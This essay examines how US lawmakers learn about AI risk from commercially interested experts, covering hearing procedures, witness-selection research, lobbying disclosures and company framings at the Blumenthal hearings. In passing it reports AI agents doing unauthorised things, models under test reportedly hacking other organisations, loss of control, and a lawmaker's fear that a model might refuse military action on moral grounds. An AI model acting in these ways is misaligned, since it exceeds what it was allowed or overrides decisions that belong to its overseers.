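# Industry experts as teachers of lawmakers on AI risk

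## How does a legislature learn about a technical subject?

Few legislators who write laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have technical training. They learn about the technology from their staff, officials, academics, the press, and the companies that build and sell it. Much of this learning happens in private, and the public part takes place at hearings, where witnesses give statements to a committee and answer its members' questions. City councils, state legislatures and both chambers of the US Congress have held hearings on AI.

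On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a ten-hour hearing on AI risks, for which BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) counts 106 speakers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, four of the main AI developers, had agreed to send representatives. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that morning that the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, expected the testimony to help members draft legislation. Menin asked the companies about the chances that their products would kill everyone, and the answer was "I don't know", which Clark (2026) used as a headline.

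A council member could take that answer as candid, since nobody has a reliable figure, or as a convenient way for the company to give the Council nothing to legislate against. The company has the knowledge needed to tell which it is, and the member mostly lacks it. The local political press was unimpressed, judging by the headline of McDonough (2026), *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*.

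In September 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a Senate subcommittee working on an AI bill, thanked a panel of witnesses and told them, "I can go down our framework and tie the proposals to specific comments". He named Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as a source of those comments. *Hearings on the Hill*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, quotes the remark as an example of testimony that feeds into legislation.

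Altman is a commercially interested expert, meaning a witness or adviser with technical knowledge whose employer or clients gain or lose money depending on what the legislature decides. Relying on such experts may narrow the kinds of harm that lawmakers discuss or cover in their bills, or it may mainly tell lawmakers things they need to know and could not easily find out elsewhere. Both could happen in the same hearing.

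### How a hearing works

People can testify before a congressional committee only if it invites them. Staff identify potential witnesses and often interview them, and then the chair, who belongs to the majority party, usually sends a formal letter, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Committees generally try to cover a range of views, but they may invite only people who hold a particular one. A few have stricter rules, such as the Senate Finance Committee, which directs staff to seek a balance of views early in a hearing and lets every member choose witnesses.

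The minority party's one formal protection on a House committee is the right to at least one day of testimony from witnesses it selects, if a majority of its committee members ask before the hearing ends. This right dates from the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970. The minority rarely invokes it. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) calls it a "backstop" because the majority, knowing that the minority could force an extra day, normally negotiates and invites some of the minority's witnesses from the start. If the minority does force an extra day, the chair still sets the date and decides whether witnesses appear singly or as a panel, and the committee judges which testimony is pertinent. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations.

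These safeguards protect one party from the other, but they don't specifically address commercial interest, because either party can pick a company executive.

Disclosure rules reveal some of a witness's interests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), a House witness must, as far as practicable, submit a written statement in advance and then summarise it briefly aloud. Witnesses from outside government must add a curriculum vitae and list any federal grants and contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that they or the body they represent received in the past 36 months and that relate to the subject. They must also disclose whether they serve as a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in it. The list does not include shares in an AI company or a company's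 funding of a professor's research. A company employee's interest is obvious from the job title, but an academic's or consultant's may not be.

Spoken testimony at a Senate hearing is short. Many committees limit a witness's opening remarks, and several allow each senator five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn. Staff often draft the questions. Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation, but do so more often in investigations. Senators can send further questions in writing, and the committee must post a transcript or recording within 21 business days. The Congressional Research Service describes these rules and practices in *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Under a five-minute limit, a senator who gets an evasive answer about how a model behaves may have time for only one follow-up, unless the staff knew enough to prepare several.

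Committees also think about staging. They can seat one witness after another so that the later one rebuts the earlier, and they place celebrities with the cameras in mind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), they may arrange the order of witnesses to present information most favourably and convey the committee's intent. Members have purposes of their own as well, and an exchange that serves those purposes may teach them little about risk. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Altman and three other technology executives, who urged a hands-off approach to AI, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*. Senator John Curtis of Utah used an exchange with Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, partly to promote his state as a site for AI infrastructure, and his office then publicised the effort in *Senator emphasizes Utah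 as a destination for AI infrastructure*.

A hearing can come before a bill, accompany it, or lead to no bill. If a committee already has a bill, the hearing usually precedes the markup, where members amend the text and vote on it. Otherwise, the hearing explores a subject or prepares for later legislation. On 30 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own and do things nobody authorised. He used it to pitch a forthcoming bill that would make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Hawley had a remedy in mind before the witnesses testified. So when a bill resembles the testimony that preceded it, the reason may be who chose the witnesses.

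### Whom Congress invites

The best evidence on witness selection covers hearings on all subjects, not only AI. For *How Are Politicians Informed*, Ban, Park and You assembled records of 74,082 congressional committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They were able to sort 732,021 of the witnesses into 18 types by employer or organisation. They also compared House legislative hearings that considered a specific bill with those that did not. The table lists the larger types, plus labour unions.

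| Type of witness | Share of witnesses, 1960–2018 | When House committees invite relatively more of them |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 24.98% | No bill yet |
| State and local government | 10.56% | No clear difference |
| Congress's own members and agencies | 9.81% | No clear difference |
| Membership associations | 9.44% | Specific bill |
| Corporations | 8.85% | No bill yet |
| Universities and think tanks | 8.45% | No bill yet |
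| Nonprofits | 7.52% | No clear difference |
| Trade associations | 6.48% | Specific bill |
| Labour unions | 2.29% | Specific bill |

Corporations, farm groups and trade associations (bodies that companies in one industry fund to represent them to government) together make up about 17% of witnesses. That is roughly twice the share of universities and think tanks, but well below the federal government's. Business witnesses are more prominent before some committees, including Agriculture, Banking, and Energy and Commerce.

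The supply of independent experts varies greatly by subject, which the average doesn't show. When a Senate committee held a hearing on the new coronavirus in March 2020, all four witnesses were senior federal health officials. When Blumenthal's subcommittee opened its AI hearings in 2023, the three witnesses were Altman, an IBM executive and a retired professor with industry ties. The government had laboratories full of virologists but nothing comparable for large AI models.

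Ban and colleagues attribute the timing in the table to what a committee wants to know at each stage. Before a chair has committed to a bill, members can focus on learning about the subject, so they call people who can explain it. Once there is a bill, they want to know who will support or oppose it, so they call groups that speak for many people or firms. Hearings on a specific bill also have a larger and more varied set of witnesses.

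The row for corporations is the most relevant to AI. Individual companies testify disproportionately when members are still working out what the problem is, while their trade associations testify when the argument is over clauses. If testimony can shape a lawmaker's basic picture of a technology, it probably does so at the earlier stage. But we would see the same pattern if companies simply have useful knowledge that committees want early. The data record only who testified, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

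Ban and colleagues also tried to measure how much "analytical" information witnesses give, meaning falsifiable statements about a policy rather than anecdote or personal experience. In House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they counted words that signal reasoning or information-seeking, drawn from a standard psychological dictionary and from earlier work on committee members' questions. They then compared types of witness, controlling for the committee, the issue and the Congress. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of such words, while unaffiliated citizens and witnesses from religious bodies used the lowest.

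The gap between officials and ordinary citizens was a modest 0.017, or about 32 extra words in an average testimony of 1,923. The score measures vocabulary, so a falsifiable claim can count even if it is false, and a fluent company scientist could score well while leaving out the most important risk. A bereaved parent could score badly and still tell the committee about a harm nobody else had mentioned.

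Party politics also affects who testifies. When one party holds the House and the other the presidency, the share of witnesses who are federal officials falls by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from universities and think tanks rises by about two points. Ban and colleagues interpret this as the House majority distrusting the other party's executive branch and looking elsewhere for expertise. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025) argues more generally that legislators choose witnesses strategically, to suit their own goals. This complicates the view that lawmakers passively absorb what industry tells them.

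### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had technical experts of its own. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study emerging technologies and advise it on scientific questions. Committees could order studies, though individual members could not. The OTA's staff also helped committees judge competing expert opinions and find their way around the scientific community. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House, which had campaigned on shrinking government, eliminated the office's funding and cut committee staff.

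Ban and colleagues tested whether committees called more outside experts after losing their in-house ones by comparing committees that had relied on the OTA with committees that had not. Between 1990 and 1995, the House Small Business Committee requested one OTA report, compared with 55 from the Energy and Commerce and the Science, Space, and Technology committees. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change over time in the other committees from the change in the heavy users, which cancels out trends common to all committees. The two groups had moved in parallel before 1995.

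After the OTA closed, its heavy users called fewer witnesses overall for a while, then recovered. Their invitations to researchers fell and stayed down through the following Congresses. Researchers had made up 7.3% of witnesses, and that share fell by at least 24%, or a little under two percentage points. Ban and colleagues suggest that it takes expertise to find experts. The OTA's staff were no longer there to identify and vet scientists, and committees had fewer staff to do it instead.

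The study counts only two committees as heavy users, and the staff cuts came in the same year the OTA closed, so the effect of the closure is hard to separate from the effect of losing staff. The study also tracked only the total number of witnesses and the share from research bodies, so it doesn't show whether companies took the seats that researchers lost, which is what critics of industry influence would most like to know. It does support the view that a legislature's ability to consult independent experts depends on already having some.

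### Legislatures with less help

Congress is better staffed than most of the other legislatures that write AI law in the United States. California's legislature sits for most of the year, and its committees employ policy staff who write an analysis of each bill before members hear it. The Texas legislature holds a regular session of at most 140 days every two years. New Hampshire pays the 400 members of its House of Representatives $100 a year each, so nearly all of them need another source of income.

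Finding witnesses, interviewing them, summarising their statements and drafting questions all take staff time. Where staff are scarce, members do this work themselves or it goes undone. Many state committees also let anyone sign up to speak on a bill, whereas Congress would require an invitation. Open sign-up prevents the chair from excluding people, but it shifts the advantage to those whose job is to follow the legislature's calendar. A company lobbyist can wait at the capitol all afternoon for a bill to come up, which a computer scientist with a class to teach probably can't do.

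### Framing, capture and subsidy

There are a few theories of how this dependence might affect the law, and they predict different things.

The simplest way experts can influence what lawmakers learn is by framing a problem, which means describing it in a way that emphasizes some causes, harms and remedies over others. A frame doesn't have to contain any false statements. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a study of Blumenthal's hearings, borrows an example from the legal scholar Ari Waldman. In more than fifteen hearings before the Senate Commerce Committee between 2015 and 2020, executives described privacy as a person's control over their own data. If privacy means control, consent forms are a reasonable remedy, and limits on how much data a company may collect hardly come up.

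With AI, framing is largely a matter of which failure modes a witness discusses. A failure mode is a specific way an AI system, or its use, can cause harm. One example is a hiring tool that scores one group of applicants unfairly. Another is misuse, where a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system, for instance by getting its help with an attack. A third is loss of control, where AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot reliably stop them. A witness who talks only about biased hiring tools, or only about loss of control, may be entirely accurate and still leave a committee with a bill that covers nothing else.

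Regulatory capture is the stronger claim that the regulated industry shapes the rules to serve its own interest instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. This usually happens because a rule may be worth a fortune to a few firms but only a few dollars to each voter, so only the firms organise. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and argues partly on that ground for leaving AI mostly to general law, such as liability for harm, and passing few new statutes. Others who worry about capture instead want stricter statutes and more independent experts.

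Information capture is the kind of regulatory capture that matters most at a hearing. The industry gains influence by controlling the technical information officials depend on, without needing bribes or campaign donations. Dickinson cites the argument that agencies lack the expertise to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively, which is one reason they have to turn to experts in the industry they oversee. This dependence is not in itself capture, since the person who knows most about a system may also describe it fairly. Showing capture would require evidence that the information was slanted or incomplete in the industry's favour, and that officials acted on it when better information would have led them to a different decision.

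The last theory treats lobbying as free labour for legislators, and it doesn't depend on deception or even persuasion. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, 2006) addresses the old puzzle of why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they aim to buy votes or change minds. Legislators don't have time to pursue every cause they support. A lobbyist who brings research, draft text and a count of likely votes reduces the work needed to pursue one of those causes, so the legislator does more on it.

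On this account, a company can change what a legislature works on without changing anyone's opinion. A senator who cares about both deepfakes and automated hiring, but gets expert help only with deepfakes, will probably end up with a deepfakes bill. This help should also matter most where staff are scarcest, as in a part-time state legislature. That does not make it harmful. Universities and safety groups can subsidise legislators too, and a bill drafted with competent help may well be better than one drafted without it. The concern is that legislators may neglect failure modes if no one pays for expert help with them.

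### From testimony to law

If industry testimony narrows what a law covers, it must do so through several steps, each of which leaves a different kind of evidence.

1. **Who speaks.** Interested experts need a substantial share of the seats, or of the private meetings. Witness lists show the seats. Lobbying disclosures, the filings in which organisations must by law report what they spent on lobbying and on which issues, give a rough idea of the rest.
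2. **What they say.** Transcripts and written statements show which failure modes they stress.
3. **What they omit.** Here one needs an independent list of failure modes to compare against, and has to check whether some other witness filled the gap. At the New York hearing the companies shared the day with former employees of AI firms, and ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) led with insiders' warnings and calls for more oversight.
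4. **Whether lawmakers believe them.** Members may discount a witness whose motives are plain. Experiments on legislators bear on this more directly than transcripts do.
5. **Whether it reaches the law.** Successive versions of a bill show what changed and when.

If any step fails, the effect stops. But useful information reaches lawmakers by the same route, so a bill could closely follow industry testimony whether companies misled the committee or taught it something true. To tell which happened, one would have to ask what the committee would have done if it had heard other witnesses, which nobody can observe directly.

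The order in which people use a phrase can mislead about who learned it from whom. Leach found senators and company witnesses using the same language in Blumenthal's hearings, and treats the industry as the source of much of it. One example is the AI "genie" that nobody can put back in the bottle, which both Senator Cory Booker and Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, used to suggest that AI's spread was unstoppable. But Booker said it at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third. Booker may have picked the phrase up earlier from another company or a newspaper, or may just have used a cliché.

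## Who has testified on AI, and what did they stand to gain?

Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024. Leach lists every witness in an appendix, which makes the witnesses easy to count, but the paper's totals disagree. One passage gives 21 witnesses, while another puts industry representatives at "ten of sixteen" participants. A recount of the 21 names in the appendix by affiliation gives the following.

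| Affiliation | Witnesses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) | 8 |
| Researcher with industry ties | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | Helen Toner, William Saunders | 2 |
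| Media company or media trade association | Danielle Coffey, Curtis LeGeyt, Roger Lynch | 3 |
| Other academics | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog, Jeff Jarvis, David Evan Harris | 4 |
| Government | David Scanlan | 1 |

Eight of the 21 participants (38%) worked for a technology company. Adding the three researchers with industry ties makes 11, or just over half, and adding the two people who had left the industry makes 13, or 62%. Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but only the broadest count comes close to supporting that. That count is a poor measure of who spoke for the industry, because it includes Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI and testified as a critic of the company.

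Companies were better represented at the start. Five of the nine witnesses at the first three hearings were company executives, and by the third hearing Senator Blumenthal already had a framework for a bill.

The list is also unusual for Congress, where federal officials normally outnumber witnesses from business. Technology and media businesses supplied 11 of the 21 witnesses, and no federal official testified. The only government witness was New Hampshire's secretary of state, who appeared at the hearing on election deepfakes. But six hearings by one subcommittee is a small sample.

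These businesses had different interests. OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a licensing scheme would have applied to them first but might also have kept out smaller rivals. Nvidia sells chips whose export the government restricts. Reality Defender and Deep Media sell software that detects deepfakes, and a law requiring platforms to check for deepfakes would have brought them customers. The media witnesses represented publishers and broadcasters who wanted AI developers to pay for their training material.

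### The Insight Forums

While those hearings were going on, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a subject moving this fast. Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" behind closed doors, without the press. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, pieced together the guest lists and some of the discussion from participants. The four hosts, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, counted more than 150 experts in all and said they had aimed each time for a mix of AI developers and users, hardware and software suppliers, academics, unions and civil rights groups.

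About 60% of the opening forum's 22 guests came from high-profile technology companies, including Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* notes that the guests also included the head of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, and Deb Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms. More than 65 senators attended but could not ask questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed-door sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent". Senator Cynthia Lummis said she had expected a "nothingburger" but had learned a lot.

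Later forums had more varied guests, though unions still supplied only 13 of the 127 people at the first seven. The forum on "high impact" uses of AI, such as lending and health care, had 16 guests, seven of them from industry by Miller's count. Several people in the room said that one of the seven, the chief executive of the facial recognition firm Clearview AI, spoke for a notable share of the time, partly because the format let people talk more freely than at a hearing. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, ran out of time to argue that banks lack safeguards against unfair algorithms. Guest counts don't show these differences in speaking time, and nobody can measure them without transcripts.

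Miller judged the national security forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Of its 21 guests, two came from civil society groups (the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice) and one from a union. Eleven came from technology and defence firms, an investment firm, a consultancy or a trade association. Several advised senators on military AI while also selling it. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official who co-founded the consultancy, recalled that the technology firms mostly wanted reforms that would make the Pentagon a better customer for their products. Many of them also urged the government to "make big bets on AI". Matthew Biggs, the union president, answered that such bets meant spending billions of dollars of taxpayers' money and needed strict oversight. The group spent little time on whether the government should buy more military AI, or on the dangers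 of doing so.

### Hearings in 2025 and 2026

Company witnesses have remained common since then. The four executives who testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 were Altman, Smith, and the heads of AMD, which makes AI chips, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The hearing was largely about light regulation and faster construction, and all four companies stood to gain from both.

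In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was one of three witnesses at the hearing recorded in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The others were the head of a defence think tank and a representative of an advocacy group that works on advanced AI. In written answers afterwards, Anthropic (2025) advised Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, permanent. A few lines earlier, it had cited its own sales to US intelligence agencies as an example of AI improving government. Anthropic was therefore advising Congress on policy while selling to the government, though its advice may well be sound, and plenty of people with nothing to sell would agree with it.

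In December 2025 two House Homeland Security subcommittees held a hearing on AI, quantum computing and cloud security. The committee's chair invited the chief executives of Anthropic, Google Cloud and Quantum Xchange, an encryption company, according to the Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) explained in its letter to Anthropic that the company had played a central role in detecting and disrupting a cyber-espionage campaign in which hackers used its model. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The disclosure form published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) lists him as representing the company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in how the attack was portrayed, but it also had first-hand knowledge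 of it that professors could not have supplied.

The following June one of the same subcommittees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, lists four witnesses:

- a vice president of Google;
- the director of the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI developers fund;
- the chief executive of Corridor Security, a start-up;
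- Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

These hearings dealt with competition and security, where companies hold much of the relevant information, so industry probably supplied a larger share of the witnesses than it does at AI hearings in general.

Critics of the AI industry also want its executives to testify, so a company witness is not always a sign of company influence. In August 2026 a group of House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. Their letter, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), cited announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that models they were testing had hacked other organisations.

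### Teaching outside the hearing room

On the evening before his first Senate testimony, in May 2023, Altman demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 House members at a dinner hosted by members of both parties. More lawmakers attended the dinner than the hearing, but the public record of what Congress learned from Altman that week covers the hearing but not the dinner.

Private briefings can also come before public hearings on the same subject. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic privately briefed the House Homeland Security Committee about Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own. CyberScoop reported that the chair of the cybersecurity subcommittee planned to hold a hearing on the topic. Google testified at the subcommittee's hearing on 4 June, but Anthropic did not. So some members had already heard one developer's account of the problem, and outsiders can't check what it included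 or left out.

Lawmakers also hold closed meetings with people from outside the AI companies. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing on the dangers of AI for senators of both parties (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google; the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark; and the risk researcher Ajeya Cotra.

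Members also bring their own worries. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April roundtable at which one congressman worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. Another asked whether it should be illegal for AI systems to make pornographic images using someone's likeness, and a third feared that a model might block military action on moral grounds.

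Companies also help pay for congressional staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has long placed scientists in congressional offices as fellows. In 2023 it added a small group of AI fellows with money from technology companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. The fellows work for the offices that host them, and there is no evidence that they took instructions from the donors. Still, the arrangement resembles the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff described, because the donors influence which subjects an office gets expert help with. Universities and think tanks also run short courses and retreats for staff, such as Stanford's AI boot camp. Members and staff must disclose trips that private sponsors pay for, but Congress does not require them to list the briefings they attend.

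### What a lobbying filing shows

Lobbying disclosures are the nearest thing to a public record of private contact. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations that lobby Congress or the executive branch report every quarter. A company with its own lobbyists reports its total lobbying expenses, including what it pays outside firms. An outside firm files a separate report of its income from each client, so adding the two figures together counts some of the money twice.

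Each report gives one sum for the whole quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It lists general subjects by code, such as "DEF" for defence, and describes the specific issues under each. It also names the lobbyists, any senior government jobs they recently held, and the chambers and agencies they contacted.

Companies vary a lot in how much they disclose under "specific issues". OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in expenses and only broad topics: AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. It names no bills, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI's lobbyists worked on one clause of one bill or made general introductions.

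The largest gap is that the federal form has no place to state a position. During 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress pushed for preemption, a federal law that would cancel or block state laws on the same subject. OpenAI and Google backed a ban on state AI rules and Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Despite their opposing positions, all three companies could have written the same words on the form.

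The filings also leave out what was said in conversations and how the money was split between issues. Testimony at a hearing does not count as a lobbying contact under the Act, so a company can testify without reporting it. Filings do not cover advice from people who have not registered as lobbyists, either. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its messaging. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so those fees stay private. Campaign donations are reported in a different system. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump.

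Some states, including Colorado, Iowa and Massachusetts, also require lobbyists to record whether they support or oppose a bill, usually with further options such as neutral, undecided or monitoring. California's quarterly reports name bills without positions, but committee analyses list the organisations that wrote in for or against a bill, which provides much the same information. Readers can therefore look up the position a company's lobbyists declared on Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, but for a federal bill they have to rely on press reports or the company's own announcements.

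### One company's filing

Anthropic is a useful case because its appearances before Congress and its filings are both well documented. It spent $1.1 million on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, when Graham testified. For April to June 2026, the quarter when it gave the closed briefing on Mythos, Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists seven lobbyists, 14 bills, and contacts with both chambers, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

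| Subject | Bills named |
|---|---|
| Chips and export controls | MATCH Act, AI OVERWATCH Act, Chip Security Act |
| Military and intelligence | National Defense Authorization Act, Intelligence Authorization Act, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, Secure and Accountable Military AI Act |
| Jobs and the economy | Workforce Transparency Act, Economy of the Future Commission Act, AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act |
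| Children | GUARD Act, KIDS Act |
| Other security | Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act, AI National Security Safeguards Act |

The list gives an idea of what Anthropic had at stake when it briefed the committee. Restrictions on chip exports affect Chinese competitors more than Anthropic. Defence bills could affect how it sells to the military. Anthropic also had an urgent problem with the Commerce Department, whose June export controls on the company led to its models going offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

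Most entries in the filing give only the name of a bill, followed by "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". The filing doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act passed, amended or defeated. It also doesn't connect the bills to the Mythos briefing, which may have dealt only with software security.

The lobbyists' earlier jobs help explain how a company gets a hearing. Anthropic (2026) listed three new lobbyists with government experience in its first-quarter filing. One worked for a senator for about 12 years before becoming a White House liaison to the Senate. Another was a House member's deputy chief of staff until that January. People with this experience know which staff member is drafting a bill and when help would be welcome.

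### How much money

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government. The last quarter brought in $37.2 million, 38% more than a year earlier. The analysts searched filings for terms that included "big data", "robotics" and "self-driving", and counted the whole fee even when a filing also covered other subjects, which pushes the figure up. They left out companies' own filings, which pushes it down. The total is therefore good evidence of growth but a rough guide to spending on AI policy.

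Some of that money came from the AI industry's opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers, spent more than $1 million on lobbyists in 2025, about as much as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Companies' own reports give a clearer picture of 2026. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter and OpenAI spent $1 million, both company records at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Both spent more in the second quarter. Anthropic spent about $3.5 million over the half-year, more than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. The table gives second-quarter figures from Axios and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

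| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.20 million |

These totals cover everything a company lobbied on. Meta's subjects included online child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure as well as AI transparency, so it didn't necessarily spend three times as much as Anthropic on AI. Issue One (2026), a campaign group, found that 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations reported spending $41.8 million on lobbying from January to June, about 10% more than in the same months of 2025.

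Meta again spent the most on lobbying among the large technology companies, at $5.9 million, according to third-quarter filings from October 2026 reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of POGO, a government watchdog. The 23% rise implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the table's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have included outside firms' reports, which could count some of the money twice. Its percentages are probably more reliable than its total.

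### What an interest does and doesn't prove

At the Insight Forum on "doomsday scenarios", Schumer asked all 17 participants for their p(doom), the probability they put on AI causing a catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that a number of them answered zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest, such as those who work for AI companies or invest in them.

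This is one participant's recollection, and Russell is himself a prominent advocate of taking the risk seriously. If he remembered correctly, self-interest may have shaped those people's beliefs, as he thought. But people who see little danger in AI are also more likely to start AI companies and invest in them. In that case, their answers of zero would be sincere and would reflect beliefs they held before they had a financial stake. A senator would still be right to notice that the seats had gone to people who were likely to say zero.

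Financial interest doesn't always lead people to play down danger either, since a warning, even a true one, can help the company that gives it. Anthropic and OpenAI both sent people to that forum, and both say publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic. According to one participant, the group discussed whether such warnings might be an attempt at regulatory capture, with the leading firms using rules to keep out competitors. Others told Miller that the group quickly dismissed the idea.

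Replacing executives with professors and nonprofit staff would remove the most obvious conflicts, but not all of them. Companies fund academic research, as Leach notes, and advocacy groups have donors with views and investments. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which got much of its money from a cryptocurrency gift worth about $665 million. Russell and Bengio signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI policy fellows in government, has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

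## How do AI companies describe the risks to lawmakers?

AI company executives usually tell lawmakers that the technology carries serious risks, but they disagree about what those risks are and what a law should do about them. A few framings have recurred at hearings since 2023, and most make a particular kind of law look like the obvious choice.

### Benefits, inevitability and national competition

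The most detailed study of these framings is Leach's analysis of Blumenthal's six hearings. In about 15 hours of testimony, Leach marked passages of one to six lines that expressed a broad idea about AI, then grouped them into themes. The three dominant themes were that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in the national interest. Leach argues that company witnesses promoted these ideas and senators took them up.

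At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI was working on tools that could one day help with "climate change and curing cancer", but that its current systems could not do so. At the second, Blumenthal listed the same two goals among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat. If the eventual benefits are that large, almost any present harm looks acceptable, and a senator who sees AI this way will prefer laws that don't slow it down. Leach thinks this focus on future benefits pushed aside harms that already affect particular groups, such as automated scams aimed at older people.

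Nvidia's William Dally told the third hearing that people could send AI software to any country "at the press of a button", which makes limits on its spread sound pointless. Altman described a choice between releasing systems gradually, so that people have time to adjust, and building something very powerful in secret and releasing it all at once. Both options assume that someone will build the system, so they present the risk as a badly managed release and leave out the question of whether to build it at all. This framing favours laws on testing and disclosure over a pause.

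Blumenthal agreed that a pause wasn't going to happen, because AI was in a "gold rush". Leach treats this as evidence that the idea of inevitability had limited what Blumenthal was willing to consider. But although Blumenthal had ruled out a pause, he was still open to strict regulation. He was complaining that the gold rush had no rules and few law enforcers, and within two months he and Hawley had published a framework that included licensing for AI developers.

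Framing AI as a national competition makes falling behind China the main danger. Dally wanted senators to weigh security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Rijul Gupta of Deep Media warned them against China's "state-driven approach". Under this framing, harms that American companies cause to Americans get less attention, and restrictions start to look unpatriotic. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind the resulting policy, that a country becomes safer by dismantling safety oversight in order to win.

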